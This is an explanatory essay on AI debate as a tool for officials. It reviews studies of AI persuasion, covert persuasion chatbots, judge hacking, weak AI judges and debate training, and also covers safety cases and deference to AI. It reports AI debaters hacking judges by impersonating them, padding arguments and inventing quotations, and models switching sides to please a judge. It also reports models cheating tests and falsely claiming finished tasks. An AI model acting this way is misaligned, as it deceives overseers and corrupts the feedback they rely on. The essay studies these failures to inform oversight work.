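The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it could supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. These limits cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

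Persuasion was more closely related to the number of claims a persuader made than to the number that were accurate. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The correlation between a persuader's share of inaccurate claims and a listener's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up" was only 0.05.

In a debate, an opponent can attack a false claim, but replying takes time. If one side makes 37 claims and the other can properly answer only ten, 27 go unanswered. If an opponent's silence makes a claim more credible, as Michael and colleagues suggested, those 27 might do more harm than in a one-sided conversation. Strict limits on length should reduce this problem. Hackenburg's experiment shows that such limits make an AI less persuasive, but it did not test whether they help a judge reach the right answer.

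Persuasion is much weaker when it has to fit unnoticed into ordinary conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. After four weeks, some of the chatbots began arguing against their users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Other people used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

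Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point (interval −1.6 to 3.7, which includes zero), while one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the covert effect was barely statistically significant and about a tenth the size of the open conversation's effect.

The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. When it raised the subject, it typically used 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Rarity can't fully explain the weaker effect, because the researchers estimated that even people who received the argument moved only about a fifth as much as those in the open conversation. People also had more opportunities to notice a slant, and those with the covert chatbot were slightly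 more likely to call it biased and less willing to recommend it.

### What persuasion studies imply for a debate

An official who reads a debate will see the arguments at length, so in that respect a debate is more like the open conversation than the covert chatbot. The 1-point finding is therefore little reassurance about debate. It is more relevant to an official who uses an AI assistant for routine work, although someone who asks about a rival power every day would give a slanted assistant far more chances to sway them than the participants did.

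The 21-point finding also doesn't show how far a debate would move an official. In a one-sided conversation, the AI uses all of its skill to push in one direction. When two copies of one model debate, their persuasive skills should largely cancel out, so the official's judgment should depend more on the evidence. A minister who would move a long way after hearing only the case for the treaty might hardly move after hearing both sides.

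The debaters' skills cancel out only if they are equal and the arguments on both sides are equally easy to make. Velez and colleagues found that their chatbot could work arguments for basic income into a conversation more naturally than arguments against it. In the treaty debate, the claim that the rival will cheat may be easier to make vivid than a calculation of detection rates. A government that set a strong system against a weaker one would also make the debaters' skills unequal.

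These studies also measured how far people's opinions moved in the direction the researchers chose, and did not test whether people ended up nearer the truth. They show that AI can change minds, which a useful debate must also do. The danger is that AI can also persuade an official of a false conclusion.

### Judge hacking

Persuasion becomes judge hacking when a debater wins by exploiting a judge's predictable errors rather than by being right. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that debaters can steer a discussion toward the judge's blind spots.

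Suppose a minister judges most questions well but gives too much weight to dramatic stories about spies. A debater opposing the treaty could turn a discussion of electricity meters into one about a famous espionage case. The story might be entirely true, and the other debater might point out that it has little to do with meters. The debater opposing the treaty could still win because the minister gives such stories too much weight every time.

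The human experiments so far probably understate this risk. Liu's team told the debaters which tricks to use and did not test whether debaters would discover them through training. Carro and colleagues assigned each debater a fixed statement, so, as they acknowledge, their results describe average performance and not the worst case. A system rewarded for each win over thousands of debates could learn which arguments work on a particular kind of judge, even if nobody had listed them beforehand. But its opponent would have the same incentive to learn how to counter those arguments.

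### Possible remedies

Professional experience doesn't remove the usual biases, which matters for the proposal to use trained judges in AI debate. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, lists controlled experiments in which magistrates or jurors showed confirmation bias, were influenced by how a question was framed, and neglected base rates, or how often something usually happens. Neglecting base rates would be a serious fault in judging whether a treaty will be ratified. The experiments don't show whether training designed for AI debate would make these mistakes less common.

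Another proposal, from Liu and colleagues, is to give judges explicit criteria by asking them to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide. In their study, judges who explained their verdict by citing physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for other judges who gave an explanation. This doesn't prove that telling all judges to look for physical evidence would help, since the judges who cited it may have been more careful or had easier stories.

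Liu and colleagues also cite work on courts in which checklists and similar aids made judges' decisions more consistent, which is useful but doesn't guarantee that the decisions are correct. In the experiment with the freelancers, half of the participants received a list of questions to investigate, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without the list. Experts later reviewed the cases where GPT-4 was wrong and thought that only 39% of its questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer. A better checklist might help, but writing one requires knowing which questions to include.

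Telling AI judges to ignore rhetoric has had little success. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) describes an AI jury told to disregard speaking style and focus on the argument. Its members were unanimous in only 38.3% of decisions. The researchers had no correct answers to compare against, so they could not tell which members were right, and they did not rely on the jury for their main findings.

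The third proposal is to use a panel of judges with different backgrounds. Voudouris expects juries to help when their members make mostly unrelated mistakes, but warns that they can make matters worse when members share a bias. If seven people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 71% of the time. But if a debater finds a question on which each person has a 40% chance, the majority will be right only 29% of the time, so adding judges helps the debater.

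Carro's human judges were most accurate when they voted, but the debaters were not looking for errors that all the judges shared. Results from AI panels are less encouraging. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), no jury clearly outperformed the best single judge, and a jury of three language models repeated 82 of 83 confident errors made by a specialised grading model.

A diverse panel judging a treaty might include an engineer, a diplomat and someone from outside government. They would probably make different mistakes about electricity meters. But if they had all read the same intelligence assessment of the rival, their different professions would offer little protection against an error in it.

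### Judges who never learn they were wrong

A government could test whether rhetoric sways its judges without knowing any correct answers. Liu's figure of 8.6 points compares verdicts when one side uses a trick with verdicts when the other side does, and the calculation doesn't use the culprit's identity. Officials could judge two versions of a treaty debate, one with jargon in the case for joining and the other with jargon in the case against. A consistent difference in their verdicts would show that jargon affects them. The test would not show which verdict was right, and it would cover only the tricks somebody had thought to try.

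Learning from mistakes is much harder when there is no known answer to check against. The participants in Liu's study began with a practice case and found out immediately whether they had solved it, but a minister's approval of a recommendation is no evidence that the recommendation was correct. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* makes the same point about research tasks that people struggle to supervise, and adds that these tasks lack the feedback needed to correct errors.

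A staged violation could provide that feedback for the claim about inspectors. An official who was too impressed by technical language would discover the mistake when the inspectors missed the hidden computers. Ratification also gives feedback, but slowly and in small amounts. Liu's team needed 369 judges to detect the combined effect of four tricks, and could not establish the effect of any single trick. A minister who decides on three or four treaties in a career could not detect a bias of that size from the outcomes.

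People will never get feedback on whether the rival would have raced. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list limited counterfactual reasoning among five weaknesses in human supervision of AI in *AI alignment is a human problem*, so people may most need correction on counterfactual questions like this one. A system trained on a minister's verdicts would learn to appeal to the same uncorrected assumptions each time.

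No later outcome will settle whether the added safety is worth the lost lead, but the minister's own opinion may change. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The minister might similarly agree during a debate to give up six months of lead, then regret it once the treaty was in force. That regret would show that the minister's view had changed, but not which view was better.

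## Experiments with AI judges, and whether training carries over to uncheckable questions

Training models to debate takes far more verdicts than people could give, so researchers usually have a weaker AI model judge a stronger one. The weaker model stands in for a person supervising a more capable system, although it may miss different errors than a person would.

### Nine sets of questions

Kenton and colleagues ran a broad early test in 2024. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models judged. The questions came from nine sets on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science. In three sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, everyone saw the same material, so a weaker judge's only disadvantage was its lower ability.

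Debate beat consultancy on every task, but comparing debate with a judge that answers alone is more informative. On tasks with an article hidden from the judge, every judge except the weakest did better with debate than alone. Judges did better still when they read the article themselves, so a minister with time to read a report should probably read it instead of hearing a debate about it.

On text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, most of the benefit of debate disappeared. GPT-3.5 gained slightly, an older Gemini model showed no clear gain, and the weakest judge did better without the debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro became less accurate when it judged debates between copies of itself. The AI judges in Carro's later experiment also had mixed results.

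The 2024 study also compared debate with open consultancy, in which a single adviser chooses which side to argue. On the text questions with nothing hidden, the adviser chose the right answer 84% of the time, and judges tended to accept its choice whether or not it was right. When an opponent argued back, judges caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones. Overall, debate was at best about as accurate as open consultancy.

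To illustrate that trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a judge accepts 95% of a lone adviser's right advice and 80% of the wrong advice, and that these figures fall to 85% and 50% when an opponent argues against the adviser. If the adviser is right 84% of the time, the judge's overall accuracy falls from 83% to about 79%, but the share of all cases in which the judge accepts wrong advice also falls, from about 13% to 8%. A government should prefer the debate if acting on bad advice would do much more harm than ignoring good advice.

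### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) examines why debate helps some judges and not others when nothing is hidden from the judge. One model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic says whether it agrees. The judge then decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic.

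The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, the average of how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A judge that approves everything therefore scores badly even if most solutions are correct. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had worked anything out for itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic (points) | Judge did its own checking, without critic → with critic |
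|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The critic helped in three of the five pairings, and the small changes in the other two could easily be due to chance. When the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, the first gain in the table fell to 7.3 points but remained statistically significant.

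In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge. Those judges also did less checking after the critic had spoken, and tended to summarise what each side had said. The whole benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals made no difference. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions.

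Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the three successful ones also used the most capable models. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added mathematics problems and instead described the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge. If general ability is enough, a capable minister should benefit from debates on most subjects. If the critic has to know more than the judge and the judge has to check the critic's claims, the same minister might benefit from a debate about electricity meters but not from one about the rival's intentions.

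The May paper recommends testing in advance whether the critic outperforms the judge on the kind of question at issue. This requires questions with known answers. Engineers could create them for inspections by staging many violations, but nobody could create them for what rivals would have done without treaties. Even a diligent minister couldn't check the critic's claims about that, and would have to rely on summarising testimony, as the unsuccessful judges did.

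### Fact-checks that misled the judge

Letting a judge check only a few claims may do more harm than good. In April 2026, one experimenter posted a small, informal test of this on an online forum. An AI model wrote descriptions of three invented continents, each with several states, and 106 questions about them. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened the targeted state's economy relative to its rival's. The right answer was "strengthened", because the targeted state developed its own ironworks while its rival lost toll revenue.

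Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each question three times. The judge had not read the descriptions but could ask another model whether they supported particular claims. The table gives the percentage of debates that the dishonest side won.

| Fact-checks allowed | None | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger judge (70 billion parameters) | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Smaller judge (8 billion parameters) | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

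The larger judge often went wrong by checking an honest claim that was true in substance but wrong in some detail. For example, it checked whether a state had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text showed that the state had paid but didn't mention a dispute, and the fact-checking model answered no, which made the honest debater look unreliable. The smaller judge more often confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, then accepted that debater's answer to the main question.

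These results come from one person's test of fairly weak models, and the 20-check figure is based on only 39 debates. The larger judge had no background information about these worlds, yet it chose the right answer 98% of the time without any checks, so the right answers were probably easier to recognise than they would be in a real dispute. In the blockade example, only the right answer included specific figures.

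If a minister gives too much weight to spy stories, confirming that one is true could make the problem worse. A single check would be better used on a claim that would change the decision if it were false.

### Training models to debate

In these experiments, the debaters didn't learn from their wins and losses. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported in 2024 that training debaters to win made judges more accurate on questions about stories. An earlier attempt by others had shown no significant gain.

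In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported training one model to debate as both Alice and Bob on difficult mathematics problems, similar to those in a competition for strong American school students. The model was roughly as strong as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers compared debate with training in which the judge saw only Alice's solution, and with training that used the answer key directly.

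| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who sees only Alice's solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The answer key gave an advantage of 4.7 percentage points over the judge alone, and debate recovered 2.1 of those points, or 45%. The improvement is modest, and the researchers note that their statistics overstate its certainty because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

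They put more weight on what happened later in training. Without Bob, the judge's approval kept rising while Alice's accuracy peaked and then fell. Alice had learned to add comments impersonating the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training these appeared in about 90% of her solutions. The judge's analysis shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability would matter a great deal on questions without an answer key, because nobody could measure accuracy to know when to stop training.

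Bob also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long arguments. In early trials with no length limit, his criticisms grew longer until he won almost every debate. The researchers think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on Bob's criticisms prevented it here, but they can also stop him from explaining a subtle error properly.

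A developer without an answer key could notice that Bob was winning every debate. If Bob won half the time, it would be much harder to tell whether he was winning the debates he should win. The researchers could measure this because they had the answers. Another group, working on easier mathematics problems, found that training made solutions more accurate while the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

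Instructions to be honest did not restrain Bob either. In one version of his prompt, he was instructed to put the truth first and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but by the end he rarely conceded, because he was rewarded only when Alice lost. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, the same reward pressure led her to ignore the instruction and solve the problems.

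The judge's ability also mattered. When the judge could not reason at length, Bob began to invent quotations and claim that Alice had misread the question. Letting Alice reply restored much of the lost accuracy, although she also used capital letters and accusations. This suggests that rebuttals may help in training, even though they added nothing in the May study, which involved no training.

In a separate trial, the researchers used the answer key to reward Bob for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, and he improved only slowly. When they rewarded him just for saying whether Alice was right, he learned to do it reasonably well. A debater that can tell which answer is correct may therefore still struggle to convince a weaker judge of it.

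### From mathematics to questions nobody can check

A government doesn't have the correct answers to questions about what rivals would have done, so it can't train a system on them. It could train debaters on questions with known answers and hope that their skills carry over. Finding the step an argument depends on and answering objections directly are useful in both mathematics and treaty advice.

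Some evidence supports this hope. Models already perform well on some tasks that have no clear marking scheme, such as writing, and some people expect training on a widening range of checkable tasks to improve performance on uncheckable ones. In its own summary of Kenton and colleagues' work, Google calls debate a potentially hopeful direction for such tasks. In the mathematics experiment, training with a judge also carried over to new problems better than training with the answer key, when measured by the reward the model earned in each case.

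That last result can also support the opposite conclusion. When Kenton and colleagues trained the model on only a fifth of the problems, without Bob, it still learned to please the judge on unseen problems, while training on the answer key carried over less well. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across questions, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. If so, a habit of exploiting the judge might carry over to the treaty debate more easily than a habit of careful reasoning.

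*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues more generally against relying on transfer. It is about AI systems that do safety research, but the argument also applies to strategic advice. It distinguishes tasks that merely lack precise criteria from tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. People can't define exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but they can recognise one. Similarly, readers can give useful feedback on writing without having precise criteria for it. A model's success at writing may therefore come from that feedback, so it is weak evidence that the model will succeed on questions where people's feedback would be wrong.

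The paper's main objection is that developers can't directly measure whether the training carries over. Suppose they train debaters to predict which past treaties governments ratified, then use them to argue about whether a rival would have raced without a treaty. To check whether the training carried over, the developers would have to evaluate the debaters on the second question, which they couldn't do in the first place. They would need either a theory of generalisation good enough to predict the result or a better way to evaluate the answers. Debate is one of the proposed ways to evaluate such answers, so using it to confirm that debate training worked would be circular.

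The paper also cites evidence that some models behave worse as tasks become harder. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible task in 29% of samples. Newer models have replaced both, and programming is very different from diplomacy. Still, these results are a reason to test how debaters behave when no good answer is available, as well as on questions with answers.

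### Five reports and one source

Good judgement on individual questions may also not carry over to a conclusion that combines many of them. Suppose five intelligence reports each conclude that the rival would have raced without the treaty. Each report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false, so it favours the claim by 3 to 1.

If the reports are independent, the judge should multiply their odds:

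3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243.

A judge who began at even odds would then favour the claim by 243 to 1, a probability of about 99.6%. If all five reports repeat one official's account, they count as one report, and the odds are 3 to 1, or 75%. If three reports come from one official and two from another, the odds are 9 to 1, or 90%.

The judge usually won't know for certain whether the reports share a source, and even a small doubt has a large effect. Suppose each source supports the claim 75% of the time when it is true and 25% of the time when it is false, and there is a 10% chance that all five reports come from one source. The odds that the claim is true are then

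(0.9 × 0.75⁵ + 0.1 × 0.75) / (0.9 × 0.25⁵ + 0.1 × 0.25),

or about 11 to 1. A 10% doubt has reduced 243 to 11. The reason is that five independent sources would almost never all be wrong together, while a single source is wrong fairly often. If the claim is false, a shared source is by far the likeliest explanation for five reports that agree.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives a similar example, in which ten research papers all depend on one unrecognised assumption, and argues that existing debate protocols have no satisfactory way to combine such evidence. A debate can establish that Alice describes each of the five reports accurately and that each favours the claim by 3 to 1, but the combined odds can still be wrong by a factor of 81 even if all those judgements are correct.

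If Bob knows that all the reports come from one official, he could win by pointing this out. But two copies of the same model may both miss the connection, since they learned from the same data. Evidence can also be connected by a shared assumption instead of a person. For example, five studies of inspections might use different methods but all assume that the rival can't tamper with the electricity meters. Evidence that it can would undermine all five.

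Analysts can diagram which pieces of evidence depend on which others, as safety engineers already do when combining evidence. This helps with connections that somebody has noticed. The paper also proposes testing whether AI systems account for such connections, using sets of related events whose outcomes are known. Asking a system to pick the few most important reports would simplify the diagram, but the minister would then have to trust its choice.

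### Relying on AI where feedback is poor

Governments may come under pressure to rely on AI judgement before researchers solve these problems. Ryan Greenblatt considers what that would require in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), which is mainly about handing the management of AI risk to AIs. The systems must not secretly work against the people they advise, must make a real effort on tasks that nobody can check, and must have sound judgement in fields where feedback is poor or absent. Greenblatt suggests matching the best human experts as a rough standard.

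Greenblatt assumes that developers have separately dealt with secret disloyalty and other reasons a system might behave differently in tests. Tests of its judgement could then take several forms:

- Developers could keep a well-understood field out of a system's training data and see whether it makes sensible progress there from an early starting point. Experts who know how the field developed could judge the results.
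- They could ask a system that has never trained on forecasting to forecast as well as it can, then compare its answers with what happened.
- They could train systems under supervision of varying quality and measure how performance changes on tasks that better supervisors can check.

The last test most closely resembles the treaty problem. Developers could train one set of debaters with a judge who spends a minute on each debate, another with a judge who spends an hour, and a third with a judge who spends a day, then test all three on questions with known answers. If the debaters trained with the one-minute judge did much worse, training with a judge who can't evaluate counterfactuals would probably hurt performance too. If all three did equally well, that would be encouraging, but applying the result to a judge who can never know the answer would still be an extrapolation.

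Greenblatt expects these tests to help improve systems but not to provide high assurance. Good strategic decisions seem especially hard to test against historical examples. Greenblatt suggests, among other things, that people keep making the strategic choices for a time while AI systems take on other work. In the treaty example, AI systems could analyse the inspection data and prepare the arguments, and ministers would decide whether to join.

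### Low stakes and one-off decisions

Debate could still be useful with an error rate above zero if no single error did much damage. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, developed this idea in its 2025 safety case sketch. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The sketch covers an AI system that does research inside a sealed data centre, which its operators regularly reset. The argument depends on four claims:

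1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. A system that plays well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate that low once the system is in use.
4. Errors at that rate can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The last claim is true only where stakes are low, meaning that a few bad decisions can cause only a little damage. Suppose a system takes 100 actions, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong. If it takes ten wrong actions to cause a disaster, the chance of disaster is less than one in ten million. If it takes only one, the chance is about 63%. Real errors may not be independent, so the sketch allows for a hostile system coordinating them.

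Joining the treaty is a single action that may do serious damage on its own. A 1% average error rate would offer little protection if the errors were concentrated on questions like this one. Continued training would come too late to correct the decision, and it would require someone to know that the decision had been wrong. UK AISI acknowledges that its third and fourth claims both fail when stakes are high.

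The sketch also excludes questions that involve value judgements, and chooses a field where its authors expect less systematic human bias. Treaty advice meets neither condition. Even for research questions, UK AISI expects good human judgement to be among the hardest parts of the argument to secure. Developers could measure people's accuracy in mathematics, but the result might not apply to fields without known answers. In those fields, developers could look for familiar biases but might miss unfamiliar ones. The authors don't think current techniques make the overall argument strong.

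One of the sketch's safeguards is to debate an important research paper several times and use it only if it passes every time. A government could do the same with a recommendation. Repeating the debate, like taking votes among several judges, helps only if the mistakes are not shared. A judge with a fixed belief about the rival, for example, could approve the same bad advice every time.

A government might reduce the risk more by changing the decision itself. It could propose a six-month trial of inspections at a few data centres, with the right to withdraw, before it accepts any limit on training. A mistake would do less harm, and the trial would show whether inspectors could get into the buildings and read the meters. The trial would not show what the rival would have done without the treaty, and a rival that planned to cheat later would have good reason to behave well during it.

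## Experiments on questions with no agreed answer

Researchers can't measure a judge's accuracy on a question with no agreed answer, but they can record which side wins, whether the verdict changes when the speakers swap places, and how sure each debater is of winning. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, gathered this kind of evidence from debates on moral dilemmas and contested opinions. They also asked each model for its own view beforehand, to compare what it argued with what it seemed to believe.

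### What a debater believes

AI debate relies on lies being harder to tell than to refute. Experiments with an answer key treat the debater assigned the wrong answer as the liar, but Carro and colleagues point out that lying means asserting something one believes to be false. A debater who sincerely believes a wrong answer may defend it as well as an opponent defends the right one. But if models argue less well for answers they don't believe, a debate might reveal what they believe even when nobody knows the truth.

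The researchers started with 300 questions. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Fifty were contentious questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times, then answered a reworded version. The researchers treated each model's most common answer as its belief and dropped every question where rewording changed any model's answer, which left 145 questions.

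This is a thin definition of belief, and the researchers call their method relatively weak. The filter also removed more than half of the questions, those on which the models' views were least settled. A government's question could easily be one of them, if a system answers that a rival would have raced under one wording and that it would not have under another.

The four models then debated one another, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. Each debater made three statements of up to about 200 words and was not allowed to concede. In simultaneous debates, neither side saw the other's current statement before writing its own, and the judge read each debate in both orders. In sequential debates, one side always replied to the other.

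### Pleasing the judge and persuading it

Before each sequential debate, one model chose which side to defend after reading a description of the judge. The researchers wrote these descriptions to clash with the model's own view. For example, a model that put duty above retribution read that the judge was vindictive and inclined toward vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side the judge would prefer, but rarely abandoned their own view without a description. A difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

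Switching sides was a sensible tactic, since the models were instructed to convince the judge. But it would mislead a minister who let a system pick its side and took the choice as its honest opinion. Having an opponent did not reliably reduce switching. Claude and Gemini switched less often in debates than in consultancy, but the two OpenAI models switched more often in debates.

To compare persuasiveness, the researchers used Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict who will win. In simultaneous debates, o3 scored 110.7, Claude 12.9, GPT-4o −35.3 and Gemini −88.3. The gap between o3 and Gemini implies that o3 would beat Gemini about 76% of the time. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their own views than against them. When both argued for their own views, Claude was almost as persuasive as o3, despite its much lower overall rating.

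The judge's opinions alone might explain this result, even if sincerity had no effect. On average, the judge chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of the 24 simultaneous-debate evaluations, regardless of which models were arguing. A judge choosing at random would average about 58%. The judge's figures were 85.9% for sequential debates and 77.7% for consultancies. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role.

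If the judge always follows its own opinion and shares a debater's opinion on 80% of questions, the debater will win 80% of the time when sincere and 20% when insincere, even if its arguments are equally good in both cases. Models probably do agree on many of these dilemmas, such as whether a personal trainer should claim extra qualifications. The researchers did not measure the judge's opinions in advance, so they can't rule out this effect. Debates between models with opposite beliefs would be a better test.

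Sincere arguments won more often, but another model, GPT-5-chat, tended to rate the insincere ones as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments written by the same debater, one for the debater's own view and one against it. It picked the sincere argument as the less aggressive one about 54% of the time.

Carro and colleagues suggest that insincere arguments may be more elaborate because lying takes effort, although they doubt how far this applies to AI. An unpopular position may instead simply need more support to sound reasonable. The two results also come from different judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which read whole debates, and GPT-5-chat, which read single arguments. In any case, a minister should not treat a polished, well-documented case against the treaty as a sign that the system believes it.

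### Who speaks first

In sequential debates, the judge favoured the second speaker, who won far more often than chance would explain in five of the six pairings of models. Each pairing held 290 of these debates. An unbiased judge would choose the second speaker about 145 times, and the probability of choosing it 163 or more times would be about 2%. The second speaker could respond to everything the first speaker said and also spoke last.

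By contrast, the human judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* favoured the first speaker, most strongly in debates without rhetorical tricks. In those debates, they identified the culprit 75% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 32% of the time when that debater spoke second. Differences between the stories could explain much of this gap, since accuracy ranged from 29% on one story to 72% on another.

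In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had two copies of a weak model and one stronger model take turns answering questions, then settle each answer by majority vote. They changed only the order in which the models spoke. When the stronger model spoke last, it had less influence and the group made more mistakes.

Speaking order can also affect political debates. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes debates on abortion, climate change and gun violence between models playing a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral speaker. Early in the debate, all three leaned further right when the Republican had opened and further left when the Democrat had. By the closing remarks, the difference had mostly disappeared.

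The rules probably explain some of these contradictions. Speaking last is an advantage if debaters can't concede, but if they can adopt each other's answers, the first speaker can steer the others towards their own answer. A government therefore can't correct for speaking order by assuming that it always favours the first speaker or always favours the last. It could instead have the debaters write simultaneously and show each order to half of the judges.

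### Sincerity is not truth

Suppose that sincere debaters really do have an advantage. When two copies of one model debate a yes-or-no question, they start with the same belief, so one argues for it and the other against it. Let b be the probability that the belief is correct, and s the probability that the sincere side wins, whether or not it is correct. The verdict is then correct with probability

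b × s + (1 − b) × (1 − s).

If the model is right about 90% of such questions and the sincere side wins 80% of debates, the verdict is right 74% of the time. If the model is right only half the time, the verdict is also right half the time, however well the debate exposes insincerity. If the model is right 40% of the time, a debate that detects sincerity better would make the advice worse, because the verdict is right 44% of the time when the sincere side wins 80% of debates and only 40% when it always wins.

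So such a debate can at best recover what the model already believes. This would help a government whose AI adviser was hiding its real opinion, but not one whose adviser was honestly mistaken.

Staged violations could provide an estimate of b for questions about inspectors, but no comparable test exists for questions about what the rival would have done without the treaty. If the histories in a model's training data mostly describe states that raced whenever they could, both copies of the model may believe that this rival would have raced too. The debater arguing for that view would then be sincere and might be persuasive, even if the view is wrong. Using models from different companies may not help much, since they probably learned from many of the same books and newspapers.

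### When both sides expect to win

Researchers can sometimes show that debaters are wrong without knowing the answer, when the debaters' claims conflict. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* applies this idea to confidence. Ten models held 60 debates on six policy motions, including one to create a single carbon market for the G20 countries. After each of three speeches, the debaters privately estimated their probability of winning. Exactly one side wins each debate, so accurate probabilities would average 50%.

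| Who debated | Average confidence after first speech | Average confidence after last speech | Debates in which both sides ended above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |

The debaters' confidence averaged 83.3%. Each debater stated its confidence before seeing the opponent's latest speech, so each could have had some reason to rate itself ahead, but that doesn't explain such a high average. Their confidence also rose after receiving objections. When the researchers asked them to consider how the opponent might win, it rose by only about three points. These models date from early 2025. Newer ones may do better, and could be tested the same way.

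The test concerns a debater's chance of winning, which is different from the chance of being right, because a debater may correctly expect to win with a false argument. The test also can't identify which side is overconfident. If one debater claims an 85% chance of winning and the other claims 80%, the total is 165%, which is 65 points too high, but either debater could have the stronger case.

An AI jury of six judges, two copies each of three models, voted on who won each debate. It was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions. One judge dissented in 11 debates, two dissented in 19, and seven debates were tied at three votes each. A 5–1 or 3–3 split is possible only if two copies of the same model disagreed about the same transcript, so this happened in at least 18 debates.

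The side opposing the motion won 71.7% of the debates, although the researchers had tried to write balanced motions. That side may have argued better, or the judges may have preferred the status quo. A minister would have the same doubt about a jury's vote against joining the treaty.

### Substitutes for accuracy

Even without knowing the answers, a government could measure sincerity, consistency, calibration, agreement among judges, and the concessions each side makes in a treaty debate.

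To check the system's sincerity, officials could ask fresh copies of it whether inspectors would catch a violation, varying the wording and never mentioning the minister. If the answers differed from the side the system chose to argue in front of the minister, that would suggest it was tailoring its advice. Even if they matched, the advice could still be wrong, or the system could have recognised the check and kept its answers consistent.

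Consistency is easier to measure because officials can repeat the debate with different debaters, wordings and speaking orders. A minister should give little weight to a recommendation that keeps changing. But a stable verdict may mean either that one side has much better arguments or that the judge is ignoring the arguments. Officials could find out which by changing the evidence. For example, if they added a fictional report that inspectors had missed three of four staged violations, a judge who was paying attention should become less confident in the inspections.

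Checking for consistency is probably most useful when deciding whether the added safety is worth the lost lead. Repeating the question in different words can show that a minister's answers conflict, but it can't resolve the conflict. A minister whose answer changes with the wording needs to think further before signing.

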